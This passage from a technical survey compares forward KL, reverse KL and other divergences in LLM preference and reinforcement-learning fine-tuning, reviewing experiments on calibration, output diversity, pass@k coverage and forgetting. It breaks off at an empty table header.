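"Close enough" means very close here. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.125 nats, and to guarantee a change of no more than 10 percentage points, D must be below 0.00125 nats. In the earlier example of a model that became overconfident by 25 points, the reverse KL was 0.20 nats, which is too large for the bound to rule out any change. This bound rests on Pinsker's inequality, and like the earlier bound from that inequality, it gives a reason to limit the distance from the base model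 but no reason to prefer forward KL.

The accompanying experiment fits that reading. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH data with each divergence at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and treated the model's relative probabilities for the preferred and rejected replies as its confidence. Calibration error rose during training, but less with a larger β. They do not rank the divergences based on these curves. The test measures confidence about which reply people prefer, so a model could do well on it and still overstate its confidence about facts, or stop saying "I don't know".

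### Fitting a target under four divergences

In f-DPO, the divergence measures distance from the base model. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) instead uses it to measure distance from an explicit target distribution. Its method, f-DPG, trains the policy to match that target under any chosen f-divergence. The targets came from classifiers and word lists, not human comparisons, but the study is the other main source for the claim that the choice of divergence controls output variety.

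The method works like reinforcement learning, except that the reward for each sampled text, −f′(policy/target), depends on the current policy. If the policy generates a text 100 times less often than the target, the reward is 100 under forward KL, about 4.6 under reverse KL and 3.9 under Jensen-Shannon. If it generates the text 100 times more often, the rewards are 0.01, −4.6 and −0.7, respectively. Both reverse KL values leave out a constant. Forward KL depends on rare, very large rewards, which make its gradients noisy. Reverse KL gives the largest penalty to texts the policy generates too often.

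Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) towards the usual RLHF target at β = 0.1, with a reward for positive sentiment. The results matched the textbook account of mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive and most fluent texts, but also the least varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.70 compared with 0.62 for forward KL. It brought the model closest to the target as measured by reverse KL, but failed to reduce the other three divergences.

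The result was different on a second task, where the target favoured texts containing a particular word, such as "amusing" or "Wikileaks". The table shows averages over four words.

| Divergence from the target | Texts containing the word | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% | 0.66 |
| Total variation | 60% | 0.67 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66% | 0.67 |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 0.66 |

Here forward KL learned the least and gained no variety in return. It ended further from the target in forward KL, the quantity it was minimizing, than the other methods did. Go and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients were the cause, but larger batches reduced the noise without closing the gap. Forward KL did worse even though they chose the training settings to suit it and then used the same settings for the other divergences.

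They also tested whether the result depends on what the policy can represent. They took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, which a network of the same design can represent exactly. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first, but the policy then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. Forward KL made slow progress and on one measure moved away from the target. This agrees with the earlier theory for flexible families. The early drop also shows why reverse KL can look worse than its optimum if training stops too soon.

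Kruszewski and colleagues suggest separating the effect of the training path from the effect of the optimum by starting with forward KL and gradually shifting towards reverse KL. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained with reverse KL throughout, the training path affects how much variety survives. *APO* (2025) proposes such a schedule for RLHF, intended to keep early training stable and reach a higher reward later.

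Across the sentiment, word and gender tasks, reverse KL tended to produce high scores and low variety, and forward KL tended to produce low scores and high variety. Jensen-Shannon always gave one of the best trade-offs between the two. On the sentiment task, the ranking of the divergences stayed the same from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Go and colleagues expect it to hold for larger models, but the series included only GPT-2 models, and 1.5 billion parameters is still small.

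One of their tasks is more relevant to preserving proportions. It required half of the generated biographies to contain more female than male pronouns, and reverse KL came closest to meeting that requirement, apparently with lower entropy. A developer who cares about a particular proportion can write it into the target, and a mode-seeking fit can then achieve it.

### f-PO and the two meanings of "reverse KL"

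*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also measures distance from the target, but trains on pairs of answers. For each pair, the target assigns the preferred answer a probability just below 1, and the policy assigns it σ(m), where m is the DPO margin β(log u_w − log u_l). The loss is an f-divergence between these two distributions over the pair.

If f(u) = −log u, this loss becomes ordinary DPO. Han and colleagues call that case reverse KL because they put the policy first and the target second. In the terms used here it is forward KL, an average over the target. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) also describes DPO as forward KL from the optimal policy. So DPO has a reverse KL penalty toward the base model and a forward KL fit to the target. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* instead uses "forward" for the standard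 penalty, KL(policy‖base).

DPO's forward KL fit doesn't guarantee much coverage, though. Even with unlimited samples, it fits a distribution proportional to policy^β · base^(1−β), which is mostly the base model at β = 0.1. A close match between two such blends is therefore weak evidence that the policy itself covers its target.

According to *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), the training methods KTO, BCO and KLDO estimate the divergence between preferred and rejected answers, using total variation, Jensen-Shannon and KL respectively. Readers can't tell from these divergences how each method penalizes distance from the base model.

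On the HH data with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 chose f-PO's replies over the dataset's preferred replies 56% of the time, compared with 37% for DPO. Those DPO results came from an earlier paper, but Han and colleagues also varied the divergence themselves and found that f-PO beat DPO by more than 20 points. The best setting was α = 0.1, which is close to a reverse KL fit to the target. A mode-seeking fit therefore gave the best quality, as the f-DPG work would lead us to expect, but the main experiments didn't measure variety.

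Han and colleagues then tested f-PO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, f-PO beat SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 points after a correction for length. These runs don't test preservation, because both methods replace the ratio to the base model with the policy's own average log-probability per token, which removes the base model from the loss.

### Later tests

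Later research has mostly introduced new losses instead of repeating the original comparison on larger models. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) retested f-DPO and f-PO, but again on Pythia 2.8B. Both methods showed a trade-off between win rate and variety, as before.

Their own family of losses is more informative. Its members all have the same optimum as DPO and differ only in how much weight they give each pair during training. Several still produced both a higher win rate and higher entropy than DPO. The reverse KL penalty and the target were unchanged, so the improvement must come from the path training took and where it stopped. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method reached a length-corrected win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but this measures quality, not variety.

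## Experiments with verifiable rewards: do rare correct solutions survive?

Reinforcement learning against a program that checks answers usually makes a model better at solving problems on the first try. But in 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with or overtake their trained versions as the number of attempts grows. Deng and colleagues reported the same pattern across several model families and areas of reasoning, and Kruszewski and colleagues reproduced it for formal mathematical proofs. In the proof experiments, GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 70.0%, but the base model overtook the trained one at about 16 attempts. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 86.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 81.0%.

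### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 50% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Its pass@1 is 26%, and with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. Training then raises the first rate to 95% and cuts the second to 0.01%. Pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls to 51%, because the model now has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts.

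On any single problem, pass@k and pass@1 move in the same direction, so if average pass@k falls while average pass@1 rises, the model must have become worse at some problems. The target distribution, which is the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty, has at least the base model's average reward on every prompt, because the base model gets that reward with zero penalty. This holds for any divergence and any β. A fall in pass@k below the base model on the training problems therefore can't come from the target distribution.

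Sampling and shared weights are more likely causes. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and training samples a group of eight answers to it, all eight will be wrong about 85% of the time. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a group of eight wrong answers gives no reward signal, and updates from easier problems determine whether the model can still solve this one. Test problems are also affected only by updates from other problems, because the model doesn't train on them.

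### DPH-RL: separate losses for mastered and unmastered problems

*The Choice of Divergence* attributes the decline to reverse KL and to training without any penalty, since neither encourages the model to retain what it knew. Its method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training problem from the base model. A problem counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct (seven for Qwen models). The researchers then sample one more answer and keep the problem in the mastered set only if that answer is also correct.

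On unmastered problems, the policy trains on the reward alone, with no penalty. On mastered problems there is no reward, and the loss is a divergence computed from the stored base-model answer:

total loss = reward loss on unmastered problems + η · divergence on mastered problems

Here η plays the role of β. For forward KL, the loss on a stored answer y is the ordinary imitation loss, −log policy(y), plus a constant. For Jensen-Shannon, the loss is the generator f(u) from the earlier table, with u = policy(y)/base(y).

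Forward KL pushes a stored answer's log-probability up with constant force, even when the policy already gives that answer more often than the base model did. The forces would balance over a full sample of base-model answers, but they don't with one stored answer per problem. The Jensen-Shannon loss is lowest at u = 1, so it returns the answer to its original probability and then stops. If the answer has become rarer, Jensen-Shannon pushes it back up with at most about 0.12 times the force of forward KL at the same η, which helps explain why the experiments use an η of 0.2 for Jensen-Shannon and 0.01 for forward KL. If the answer has become more common, Jensen-Shannon pushes it back down with a force that grows without limit.

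### Results on database queries and mathematics

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases, using problems from the Bird benchmark. They tested the models on Bird, a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and six mathematics benchmarks. In the table, "one try" means the single answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. The mathematics column averages pass@k scores, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the benchmark.

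| Training | Bird, one try | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one try | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
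| α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the task the models were trained on, forward and reverse KL have almost the same accuracy on one try and almost the same pass@16, and both solve fewer problems in 16 attempts than the base model. Forward KL does better on Spider and especially on mathematics, where it matches the base model while reverse KL loses 12 points. Forward KL's small lead over the base model in mathematics comes from two extra AIME problems. If the direction of the KL decided whether rare solutions survive, forward KL should also have had an advantage on Bird.

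The scores of all the trained models are somewhat inflated, because the researchers trained each model three times and kept the run with the highest pass@16 on Bird, which is also one of the reported scores.

Other models lost less. OmniSQL-32B, a larger model specialized in SQL, went from 79.8% to 78.8% on Bird's pass@16 with GRPO, to 80.8% with forward KL and to 81.9% with Jensen-Shannon. That comparison did not include reverse KL. After training on mathematics instead, Llama's average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO and 49.6 with reverse KL, but only to 54.4 with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on average under every method, from 65.4 to 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL. But on the hardest tests, the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, the Qwen base model solved 36 within 64 attempts, compared with 32 after training with either GRPO or reverse KL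 and 37 with forward KL.

The paper also measures losses directly by taking the problems that the base model solved within eight attempts and checking how many the trained model still solves. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty kept only about 85% of them. That figure should be compared with the base model's own score on a second round of eight attempts, which would also fall below 100%. For example, a problem that the base model solves 5% of the time has only a 34% chance of being solved in any set of eight attempts.

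A separate experiment counted the different methods a model used, which pass@k does not measure. The researchers built a model that answers SQL questions in five distinct styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. The starting model used all five styles, but after GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most answers came in a single style. Forward KL preserved much more of the variety. Equally rewarded answers keep their relative proportions at the optimum under either penalty, so the collapse must have happened before training reached the optimum.

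### Mass-covering or replay?

The forward KL models in these experiments differ from the reverse KL model in more than the direction of the divergence. Reverse KL applied to all training problems and used the policy's own answers. Forward KL applied only to mastered problems and used only base model answers that a checker had verified. The forward KL models therefore kept training on old correct answers, and the paper's appendix describes their forward KL loss as a form of experience replay. With the published batch sizes, and if each of the four epochs is one pass over the unmastered problems, the models trained on each stored answer about 24 times.

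The reverse KL baseline may also make the comparison uneven. The paper describes it as the standard GRPO implementation. If that means k3 in the loss, as in the original GRPO, the baseline's penalty followed the gradient of forward KL at each token. Both rows of the table would then use forward KL, one with the policy's samples and the other with replayed answers, so the main difference between them would be replay.

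An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to hold the replay constant and change only the divergence. It would use the same mastered problems and stored answers, with no penalty on unmastered problems, and replace the forward KL generator −log u with the reverse KL generator u log u. A second control would apply forward KL to every problem without filtering for correctness. Each setting would need its own search over η, because the strength that suits one divergence may not suit another. In the SQL experiments, the model learned less with reverse KL than with DAPO when η was above 0.02, but a penalty confined to mastered problems doesn't hold back learning on the others in the same way.

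The α-divergence rows come close to the first control because they use the replay setup and α = 0.2 is near the reverse KL end of the family. On mathematics, α = 0.2 scores 9.5 points above the reverse KL baseline, and forward KL scores only 3.1 points above α = 0.2. Most of the gain on mathematics therefore seems to come from the setup. On Spider, α = 0.2 does no better than reverse KL, and pass@16 rises steadily with α, so the divergence does seem to matter there. Each setting has only one selected run, and a different η could change the order.

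The amount of replay also had a large effect. The next table shows results for different thresholds for calling a problem mastered, all with Jensen-Shannon.

| Correct base answers required | Mastered problems | Bird, one try | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| 7 of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| 6 of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
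| 5 of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| All problems in both sets | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

With the threshold at 8 of 8, the researchers stored all eight answers instead of one, which may explain why so few problems met it. In the last row, every problem contributes to both the reward and the divergence. This is the only setting in which pass@16 on Bird exceeds the base model's 75.0, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on one try. The paper advises against it, partly because a correct answer found once in eight attempts is a biased sample of the base model's answers, and partly because the policy can satisfy both losses by copying that answer.

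The recommended version of DPH-RL can easily miss rare correct solutions. It stores nothing for a problem that the base model solves once in eight attempts. For a mastered problem, it stores eight answers, and there is a 92% chance that none of them uses a method that the base model uses 1% of the time. If a solution that rare survives, it is probably because training on other answers keeps the shared weights close to their original values.

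### Filtering the base model

The target that Kruszewski and colleagues use, the filtered base model introduced earlier, has a simple formula:

target(y) = base(y)/Z if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the base model's accuracy on the problem. If the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, every correct answer becomes five times as likely. Among all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the base model, −log Z, which is 1.6 nats in the example.

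As β shrinks, the ordinary target of reward minus a reverse KL penalty approaches the same distribution. With a pretrained model that is 20% accurate and β = 0.1, the two differ by less than 0.02 percentage points of total probability. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that the loss of diversity comes from how training approaches it.

They therefore keep the target fixed and fit it under different α-divergences with f-DPG, the method of Go and colleagues. The rewards for sampled answers are:

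correct answer: (target(y)/policy(y))^α − 1, capped at 10

wrong answer: −1

Here α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL. If the policy gives a correct answer a quarter as often as the target does, that answer's reward is 3 under forward KL, 1 at α = ½ and 0.0014 at α = 0.001. The last value is practically the same as for any other correct answer, so training reduces to plain reinforcement learning on right and wrong. Larger values of α favour correct answers that the policy gives too rarely relative to the target. The cap, which keeps training stable, weakens this effect for the answers that are furthest below their target frequency. Under forward KL, an answer that is 11 times too rare gets the same reward as one that is 1,000 times too rare.

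The method needs Z, which the researchers estimated from the four answers sampled during training. Using 128 base-model answers instead gave no clear improvement.

An identity in the paper explains what the choice of α trades off. For forward KL it takes a simple form:

KL(target‖policy) = −log(accuracy) + KL(target‖policy's correct answers)

where the last term compares the target with the policy's correct answers after rescaling them to add up to 100%. Wrong answers have a moderate cost, and so does an uneven spread over the right ones. As α approaches 0, the cost of wrong answers grows without limit and the spread stops mattering. Take a problem with two correct answers, each with a target probability of 50%. One policy gives each of them 33% and is wrong the rest of the time. Another gives them 80% and 10% and is wrong only 10% of the time. Forward KL prefers the first policy (0.42 against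 0.57 nats), while at α = 0.1 the second is far ahead (1.3 against 3.5).

### Precision against coverage in Lean

The experiments used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean. The researchers trained it for 200 steps on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, sampling 256 proofs for each. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the premises, the known theorems that a proof relies on, as a measure of their variety. An entropy of 4.14 corresponds to using about 63 premises equally often, and 2.60 to using about 13.

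| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Problems solved | Entropy of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, reverse KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 | 3.23 |
| Target fit, α = 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 | 2.54 |
| Target fit, α = 0.05 | 68.6% | 84.5% | 169 | 3.19 |
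| Target fit, α = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 | 3.47 |
| Target fit, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 173 | 3.86 |
| Target fit, α = 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 | 3.87 |
| Target fit, forward KL | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 | 3.90 |

This is better evidence than the SQL experiments that the divergence has an effect, because the target, the training problems and the source of the samples stay the same as α changes. Near the reverse KL end, the model is accurate but solves ten fewer problems than the base model and uses far fewer premises. Towards forward KL, it keeps the base model's coverage and most of its variety while gaining more than six points of pass@1.

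Nearly all of the loss in coverage happens between α = 0.1 and α = 0. In Minka's example with city names, by contrast, α made no difference until it passed 0.5. The effect of an intermediate α therefore depends on the task, and a developer would have to find the useful range for each task by experiment.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 200 problems, half a percentage point is one problem, and a proof that a model finds once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of not appearing among 256 samples. In the full results, the number of solved problems falls from 172 at α = 0.04 to 163 at α = 0.03, then rises to 167 at α = 0.02. Forward KL's lead of three problems over the base model is well within this noise. GRPO's loss of eleven problems is harder to attribute to noise, and the fall in the variety of premises also suggests a real loss.

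The table also shows two ways to preserve coverage without changing the divergence. GRPO with a strong reverse KL penalty solved 174 problems, with about the same pass@1 and variety of premises as forward KL. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs matched the fit at α = 0.1. The researchers tried thirteen values of α but only one strong reverse KL penalty, so intermediate values of β might produce much the same curve.

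As with f-DPO, the models that preserved the most also learned the least. The target is correct 100% of the time, but the model trained with forward KL reached a pass@1 of only 62%. Comparing it with an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized GRPO run, taken when that run's pass@1 was also 62%, would show whether forward KL preserves more at the same accuracy or just changes the model more slowly. So far, the results support a trade-off between precision and coverage that α controls, but they don't show that α controls it better than β or early stopping.

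### Experiments in which forward KL did worse

Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL was a better penalty than forward KL. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with their version of GRPO, which penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens, and used k3-style estimates for both penalties. The table gives pass@16 in percent.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
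|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.7 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no penalty | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL scores highest on five of the six benchmarks, and forward KL does slightly worse on average than no penalty. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the policy's entropy too high for mathematics. If so, forward KL preserved more of the base model, but much of what it preserved was wrong.

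The result doesn't directly contradict Kruszewski and colleagues. They measured forward KL from a target that contains only correct answers, whereas this penalty also protects the base model's many mistakes. We also can't learn much about very rare solutions from sixteen attempts. All the trained models here beat the base model on every benchmark, so a decline may appear only with more attempts.

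The result also comes from only one small model, and details of the estimator changed the scores more than the direction of the KL did. When the researchers subtracted an average from the k3 penalty so that it could be positive or negative, reverse KL's score on MATH500 fell from 84.8 to 68.3, below forward KL's 75.2. On AIME25, the same change moved reverse KL from behind forward KL to ahead of it.

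### Forward KL as a tool for exploration

Deng and colleagues use forward KL for nearly the opposite purpose. Their method, RAPO, is meant to help a model find solutions that the base model can't reach. It combines forward KL with an entropy bonus and also flattens the reference distribution, more strongly when the sampled answer was wrong. In one of its two versions, a preference of 19 to 1 between two tokens shrinks to about 12 to 1 after a correct answer and to 4 to 1 after a wrong one. The penalty pulls the policy towards this more varied version of the base model, so even a policy that matched it perfectly would not keep the original proportions.

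The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and sampled 2,048 answers to each AIME question. The table shows pass@1024. "Forward KL" is the version of RAPO that leaves the reference distribution unchanged.

| Training | 3B, AIME24 | 3B, AIME25 | 7B, AIME24 | 7B, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
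| Forward KL | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Full RAPO | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

For the larger model, forward KL scored worst on one year's questions and best on the next year's. Each test has about 30 questions, so these differences amount to three or four questions in each direction. GRPO with reverse KL scored below the base model in only one of the four comparisons, which is weak support for the premise that the reverse KL penalty holds the model back.

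Deng and colleagues also report success on questions that the base model failed in all 2,048 attempts. On AIME24, the 7B model scored 35% on these questions with full RAPO, compared with 25% with GRPO. But the base model's score implies that the group contains at most six questions, so the 10-point gap is less than one question. The base model scores zero on this group by definition, and it might have solved some of the questions with another 2,048 attempts.

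It is hard to attribute either the gains or the losses to forward KL, because the penalty strength was only 0.001, the reference model was periodically replaced with the current policy, and the entropy bonus independently encouraged variety. RAPO's implementation also does not follow the gradient of forward KL. It estimates forward KL from the policy's own samples by adding w log w − w + 1 to the loss, with w = base/policy. By the product rule used earlier for k3, the software then multiplies each sample's gradient by −w log w. For an answer that has become a hundred times rarer, the multiplier is −460, compared with −99 for k3. For an answer that has risen from 0.1% to 50%, it is 0.012, compared with 0.998. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to stop a rare answer from becoming dominant, which suits exploration, but it pushes very strongly to restore lost answers in the few samples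 where they appear.

### Does the pressure come from expected reward itself?

The models that lost the most coverage in Lean had no KL penalty, so their losses need another explanation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers one. Its formula generalizes the earlier three-answer example, in which the more common of two correct answers pulled ahead under plain gradient ascent. If training proceeds in very small steps, the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

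d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. If both outcomes are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, both values of a equal the policy's error rate. The more common outcome therefore pulls ahead at a speed of (p_i − p_j) times the error rate.

The effect is large in the earlier example, where a base model solves a problem 19% of the time with a common method and 1% with a rare one. If we treat all wrong answers as a single outcome and train until accuracy reaches 90%, the common method rises to about 89% and the rare one falls to 0.8%, even though it always earns full reward. With a KL penalty in either direction, the optimum at the same accuracy would be 85.5% for the common method and 4.5% for the rare one.

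The paper calls complete collapse inevitable and the growth of the ratio exponential, but for equal rewards its formula implies that the drift slows as the error rate falls. Late in training, the error rate has to shrink a hundredfold for the ratio to grow tenfold. Most of the distortion happens while the model is learning to solve the problem, so a developer who stops when accuracy levels off will see a large distortion but not a total collapse. The formula also leaves out the restoring effect of a KL penalty.

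The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. Forward KL in the Lean experiments is similar, since its reward for a correct answer is target(y)/policy(y) − 1. But its numerator is the target's probability, so training moves the policy toward the base model's proportions instead of equal shares.

The paper's first test is a grid world with several equally good end points, where the correct distribution is known. On a two-dimensional grid, GRPO converged to one end point despite an entropy bonus. The new method found all of them and reduced the distance to the correct distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

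The correction estimates an outcome's probability from how often it occurs in the group of sampled answers, so applying it to written solutions requires deciding which solutions count as the same outcome. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, all correct solutions share it, and a rare solution method gets no advantage over a common one. If the outcome is the whole text, nearly every text in a group of 16 is different. Each has an estimated probability of one in 16, so all rewards grow by the same factor, which GRPO's normalization removes. The correction can protect a rare method only if another program first sorts the solutions by method, and only in groups where the rare method appears. A method with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16.

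## Experiments on forgetting: knowledge and skills outside the training task

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code or recalling facts. In the DPH-RL experiments, models trained on database queries got worse at mathematics.

Experiments find that supervised fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning with the standard KL penalty, the opposite of what the usual account of the two KLs predicts. On that account, supervised fine-tuning should cover everything and forget little because it minimizes forward KL from the example answers, while reinforcement learning should drop some knowledge and skills because it minimizes reverse KL to its target. To explain the result, we need to know which distribution each method measures distance from, on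 which prompts, and with whose samples.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. Each model learned one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, an arithmetic game. Some models learned by supervised training on correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the others learned through GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The researchers tested every model on the tasks it had not trained on, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

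| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

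On IFEval, the supervised models also learned more, which could explain some of their forgetting. But on Countdown, and for Llama on MMLU, the GRPO models learned more than the supervised ones without forgetting anything.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at the same performance on the new task, to control for how much each had learned. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning barely changed performance on other benchmarks. The supervised models got worse on those benchmarks as they improved on the new task, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

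These reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the direction of the penalty can't explain why they forgot so little. Chen and colleagues used a penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

Both groups trace the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on the policy's own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two on-policy methods caused less forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that even supervised fine-tuning causes little forgetting if the model generates new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

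Reinforcement learning may forget less than imitation because of how their gradients differ. Suppose an expert's answer contains a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.1%. Under imitation, the gradient on that word's score is 1 − 0.001, which is almost the maximum. Reinforcement learning can raise the score only when the model produces the word, so the average gradient is about a thousandth as large. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly changes how often the model writes things it already writes, whereas imitation trains it towards the expert's wording and may change weights that other tasks depend on. This is only a plausible mechanism, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't have a full explanation.

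### Two simulations and what they aim at

Chen and colleagues also looked for an explanation in a simulation. The ideal result of training was a mixture of two Gaussians, an "old" peak with 75% of the probability and a "new" peak with 25%. The researchers trained a policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

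If the policy is a single Gaussian that starts near the old peak, it loses less under forward KL (0.64) than under reverse KL (0.70), as the textbook account predicts. If the policy has two Gaussians, one near the old peak and one free to move, it loses less under reverse KL. Training with forward KL loses 0.12, while training with reverse KL moves the free Gaussian to the new peak and leaves the other largely intact. However, the policy also begins to forget under reverse KL when the free Gaussian starts far from the new peak.

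Chen and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking protects old knowledge in models with many modes. But in their forward KL runs, all the training samples came from the new mode. Forward KL can only cover what its samples contain, so it had no old knowledge to cover in these runs.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out the consequences. Their policy gives a share β of its answers in the old way and 1 − β in the new way (this β is not a penalty strength). Suppose the two kinds of answer don't overlap and the policy already reproduces each kind perfectly. The divergences are then

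forward KL from new data only: −log(1 − β)

reverse KL to a target with an old share α: β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

Forward KL is smallest when the old behaviour's share, β, is 0, so the old behaviour disappears. Reverse KL is smallest at β = α, so the old behaviour keeps its intended share, α. If a fraction λ of the supervised training data is old data, the forward KL optimum moves from β = 0 to β = λ.

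Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan present this as a difference between forward and reverse KL, but the two formulas also have different targets. Swapping the targets reverses the result. Forward KL from a mixture with an old share α is smallest at β = α, and reverse KL to the new behaviour alone is infinite unless β = 0. In this model, whether the optimum keeps old behaviour depends on whether the target includes it, not on the direction of the KL.

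The direction of the KL divergence affects sampling. If old answers have fallen to 1% of the policy's output, a batch of 32 has a 72% chance of containing none. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest drawing part of each batch from stored old examples and reweighting the samples so that the average gradient stays the same. If each answer has a 10% chance of being drawn from the stored examples, the chance of a batch with no old answers falls to 2.5%.

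The model leaves out the fact that, in real fine-tuning, old skills mostly concern other prompts. When a developer trains on chemistry questions, the target distribution covers answers to those questions and doesn't constrain code. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that reverse KL barely disturbs an old peak far from the new one, but they give each peak its own parameters. A language model uses the same weights for chemistry and coding, so training on chemistry can damage coding.

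The table applies the three questions to the main training methods. In self-SFT, a baseline used by Chen and colleagues, the model imitates its own correct answers, sampled before training begins. Replay means continuing to train on old data or on text the base model generates.

| Method | Divergence it reduces | Prompts | Samples from |
|---|---|---|---|
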